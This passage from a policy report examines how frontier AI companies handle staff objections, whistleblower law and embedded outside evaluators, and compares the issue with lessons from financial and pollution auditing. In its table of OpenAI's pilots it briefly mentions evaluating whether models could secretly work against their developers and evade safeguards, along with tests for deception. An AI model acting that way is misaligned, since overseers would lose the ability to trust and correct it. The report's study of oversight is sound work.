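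OpenAI had also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy and opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, in early January. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to any issue Beiermeister had raised.

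### Where an employee can take an objection

Anthropic's rules require it to give the unredacted version of each risk report to at least 200 employees. This makes it harder to mislead the public through redactions, because many people can compare the unredacted version with the public one. The requirement would work better if those employees could also report important differences to someone outside the company.

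The companies' safety frameworks also specify where staff can report a breach. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets them report anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promises to track and investigate concerns employees raise, and lets them ask for a summary of test results.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence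 that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors every quarter.

| Channel | Who receives the objection or the report | What the company must publish about objections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's distribution rule | At least 200 employees | Nothing |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | The executive in charge of the policy | Nothing |
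| OpenAI's 2025 framework | The company's own investigators | Nothing |
| SB 53's internal channel | Company officers and directors | Nothing |
| SB 53's outside channel | The state attorney general or federal authorities | Nothing, but the attorney general must publish anonymised totals from 2027 |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each major new model, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). But developers can meet both requirements without mentioning staff disagreement. The law would not have helped the well-being council either, because its members were advisers, not employees.

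AI workers demanded some of these protections in June 2024, in an open letter on the "right to warn". The 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and six of them anonymous, asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. OpenAI had said a few weeks earlier that it would drop such clauses from its exit agreements. The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", as quoted in The Hill, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap by protecting reports of catastrophic danger even when the developer has broken no law.

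The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and protection for employees who go public after other channels have failed. SB 53 provides neither. The employer's rules still determine what an employee may tell an outside organisation such as METR.

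## Evaluators inside AI companies, and rules for their independence

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. They use company laptops, read internal records and observe models during training, so they do not have to wait for a nervous employee to volunteer information. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators. The companies and the evaluators then spent the autumn negotiating what the evaluators could see and publish.

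### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters quotes the essay. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles let assessors control their findings but also give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

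At the end of the month, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that the companies pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no rules for how the reviews should work, so each company could choose its own evaluator and agree on the rules with it.

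### Faculty and its owner

Anthropic had already chosen its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which it named on 18 September. Faculty is a British AI company with about 400 staff, and the consultancy Accenture had agreed to buy it in January. Faculty would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but acknowledges that many details were "still being worked out".

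Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore reduce sales for its owner, Accenture.

The business group was public knowledge, but NPR found that neither company's September press release acknowledged or addressed the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the press releases. Anthropic's announcement even presented Accenture's experience of helping businesses deploy AI, which may well be relevant, as a qualification for the job.

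Anthropic was more open about money. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the matter was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

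Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could easily do without Anthropic's money, which would average $200 million a year even if Accenture received all of it. The people doing the evaluation could less easily do without it. If Faculty received a quarter of that sum, it would get $125,000 a year for each of its 400 staff. Enron, an energy company brought down by its accounting fraud in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the biggest client of the Houston office that audited it.

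Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" if people are to trust evaluators. His own position shows how closely the two sides of the business are connected. When Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, it said Warner would become its chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

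On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should not accept payment that depends on what they find, and "should not have other significant commercial business with them". Accenture probably does not meet the last condition, because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

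### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

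Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its usual practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

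Neither reply directly contradicts the story. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means everything that is not already public, the restriction covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator was sent in to learn.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch embedded teams work, which might prevent leaks but would also discourage staff from being candid. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. The votes of the FDA's drug committees suggest that this could make bias worse, because each evaluator would then depend on a single company.

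### What METR obtained

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, CNA reported. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

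In return, the six accepted binding confidentiality agreements. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that no one else at METR can see their material, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic says it will try to share details of an architecture when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic said its other partnerships, including one with Faculty, were at an early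 stage with more limited rights.

| | Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the work | Anthropic | METR, from donations |
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's" when Anthropic announced it; more limited as of October | Employee-like, with three stated exceptions |
| Publication | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | No approval needed |
| Redactions | Terms not announced | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute |
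| Other ties to Anthropic | Its owner sells Claude to businesses | Free computing, shared offices, personal relationships |

Anthropic gives Faculty, the evaluator with the larger commercial tie, less freedom to publish than METR. It attributes the difference to experience, since METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports for a year and Faculty is new to the work. That makes sense as a way to protect secrets, but a reader who wants an independent opinion would want Anthropic to give up its right of approval over Faculty first, because Faculty has more to lose.

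SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's published principles give developers no right to remove unfavourable results, but the tier's rules require Anthropic's approval for publication. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

METR's new terms do not seem to have governed everything it published that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, discloses that Anthropic could veto the whole text or redact any part of it, because the reviewers had agreed to the work before the announcement. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study from which Anthropic removed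 most of the best evidence, states that the company could redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. METR had begun that study in August, which may explain the difference. Its next reports should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It conceded that the parallel is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

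### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. Their terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can speak to |
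| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so that people above the managers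 who requested the redactions can see what was removed.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Such a ban would have prevented Wijk and colleagues from publishing anything about most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because those agents ran on an internal model.

Apollo agreed not to publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Few staff are likely to raise a concern on those terms, because six weeks earlier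 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their contacts with outsiders.

Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it regards the right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the deal. Goodfire is harder to call an independent assessor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

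Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a harsher criticism in its title and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

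The pilots are still useful because they give outsiders access to training records and unreleased models, which few evaluators had before. No law required OpenAI to offer this access, but the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was one of the main reasons to have evaluators inside.

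### Standards the evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, openness and independence. An evaluator that adopts it publishes answers to a list of questions about the conditions it worked under and its conflicts of interest. The standard cannot make a developer allow more time for a test, but it lets readers learn when time was short, as they did when SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra.

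In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much more ambitious scheme of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mostly judge a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
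| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and judge risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, and examine the relevant systems and decision-making more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Check enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

With these levels, a company would not be able to call both a week of prompting and a four-month investigation an "audit" without distinguishing them. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2, while Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1. Since nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, every current assessment depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

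To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would prevent opinion shopping. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period, so that auditors don't use an engagement to impress a future employer. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to fund audits other than having the audited company pay. Audit conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. A non-profit body with government backing would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

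Many of the contributors work for organisations that would carry out or inspect such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. But several of their proposals would restrict their own employers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on who may evaluate models. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or by other means. Those that sign it must have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate their riskiest models. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. A developer is excused from using outsiders if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such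 as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable.

After release, signatories to the Code of Practice must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must also publish how they select evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days. But the developer still selects the evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

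Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The choice of auditor matters more when an audit is compulsory, because the company then has a reason to pay for a lenient auditor, as Vale had when it needed a certificate for its dam.

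In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. Evaluators whose place inside a company was guaranteed by law would have much less to fear from publishing unfavorable findings. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves.

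### Who should pay

Evaluators need money and access, and a developer can use either one as leverage. The table compares four possible sources of money.

| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Quick to arrange | The evaluator may want the next contract |
| Donors | The evaluator offers, and the developer accepts or refuses | No fee to lose | Donors can have interests too, and may stop giving |
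| A pooled industry fund | The fund | No single company can punish an evaluator | The companies together may control the fund |
| A public body, from fees or taxes | The public body, perhaps by lottery | Neither side can choose the other | Politicians and industry can put pressure on the body |

METR is the best example of the donor model, and it has raised more money than sceptics of philanthropy expected. But critics, including Sacks, still question its independence, pointing to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has also disclosed that its need for non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

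*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out how a pooled fund could work. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. This is about what a large listed American company pays its financial auditor. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The companies' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, would convene the founders and provide the first money, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on how much control the Forum then gave up.

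Anthropic has already promised $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is at least four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. If Anthropic paid even a quarter of that yearly amount into a fund instead of investing it alongside Accenture, the fund could start with Anthropic as its only member.

### Evidence from financial auditing

Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron as a warning against letting auditors depend on their clients. More than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, in 2000 was for services other than the audit. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many other services to listed companies they audit. The act also requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Brundage and colleagues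 model their proposed inspector on the board that the act created to inspect auditors.

The evidence for these rules is more mixed than the Enron case suggests. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts, a sign of manipulated accounts. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied struggling companies and found no link between these fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. One explanation is that staying silent could damage a large audit firm's reputation and expose it to lawsuits.

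The evidence on choosing auditors is more worrying. Clive Lennox's *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) estimates that British companies would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. This suggests that their decisions helped them avoid such opinions.

Inspecting auditors seems to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allow US inspections with those in countries that block them. Auditors who could face an inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

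None of these studies assigned auditors to companies at random, so differences between the companies could explain part of the results. The best experiment on the subject was conducted at Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

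The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Other engineers returned unannounced to remeasure a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

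The repeat measurements showed how bad the old system was. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, when the true share was 59%. Auditors had therefore passed 93% of factories, and at least 52 of those 93 percentage points were wrong:

(59 − 7) ÷ 93 ≈ 56%

Most factories reported as within the limit were exceeding it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had been invented.

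Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where the pool paid them than where the factory did. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

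Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Cleaning up became the better option for some factories once a false pass was harder to buy. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole scheme.

The experiment changed the assignment, the source of the money and the checking together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. A central fund that paid AI evaluators but let developers choose them from a list might achieve much less. Pollution is also easier to check than the risk from an AI model, because an engineer can measure the same chimney with a second meter, while no instrument measures whether a model's risk is "very low". Still, much of an evaluator's work consists of test runs, and a second team could repeat a random tenth of them that the developer could not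 predict.

### Objections to assigning evaluators

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies, given the sums above. Time is a bigger burden, because evaluators need help from the same engineers who are preparing the next model. Both burdens would be heavier for smaller developers, which is a reason to limit the duty to large ones, as Illinois does.

Secrecy is a harder problem. If a lottery assigns a new evaluator every year, five organisations may have seen a developer's secrets after five years. Keeping one evaluator for longer exposes fewer secrets but gives it more time to grow close to its hosts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's six walled-off staff already work in much this way, so Anthropic, at least, considers the risk tolerable for people it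 has chosen, though it might not accept the same risk with a team that a public body had chosen by lottery.

The most immediate objection is the shortage of qualified people. Suppose eight organisations can competently assess biological risks. If three are excluded because they do other business with developers, and two more because they have exclusive contracts, the lottery can choose from only three. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several organisations combine their skills for one audit and funding the growth of the field. Until the field has grown, banning exclusive contracts may help the lottery more than banning every personal tie.

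A public body can be captured too. The US Environmental Protection Agency removed an epidemiologist from its glyphosate panel after the industry objected, and the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors whose safety it was judging. Choosing evaluators at random helps, because no official decides who evaluates a particular company, so lobbying over a single appointment becomes pointless. Lobbyists would instead try to influence the rules for getting on the list of eligible evaluators.

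Staff who leave an inspection body to work for a company it inspects can undermine independent inspections. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an employee of the board that inspects American auditors, and people at the board leaked to the firm which of its audits the board planned to examine. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A cooling-off period for AI evaluators would also have to cover the officials who assign and inspect them.
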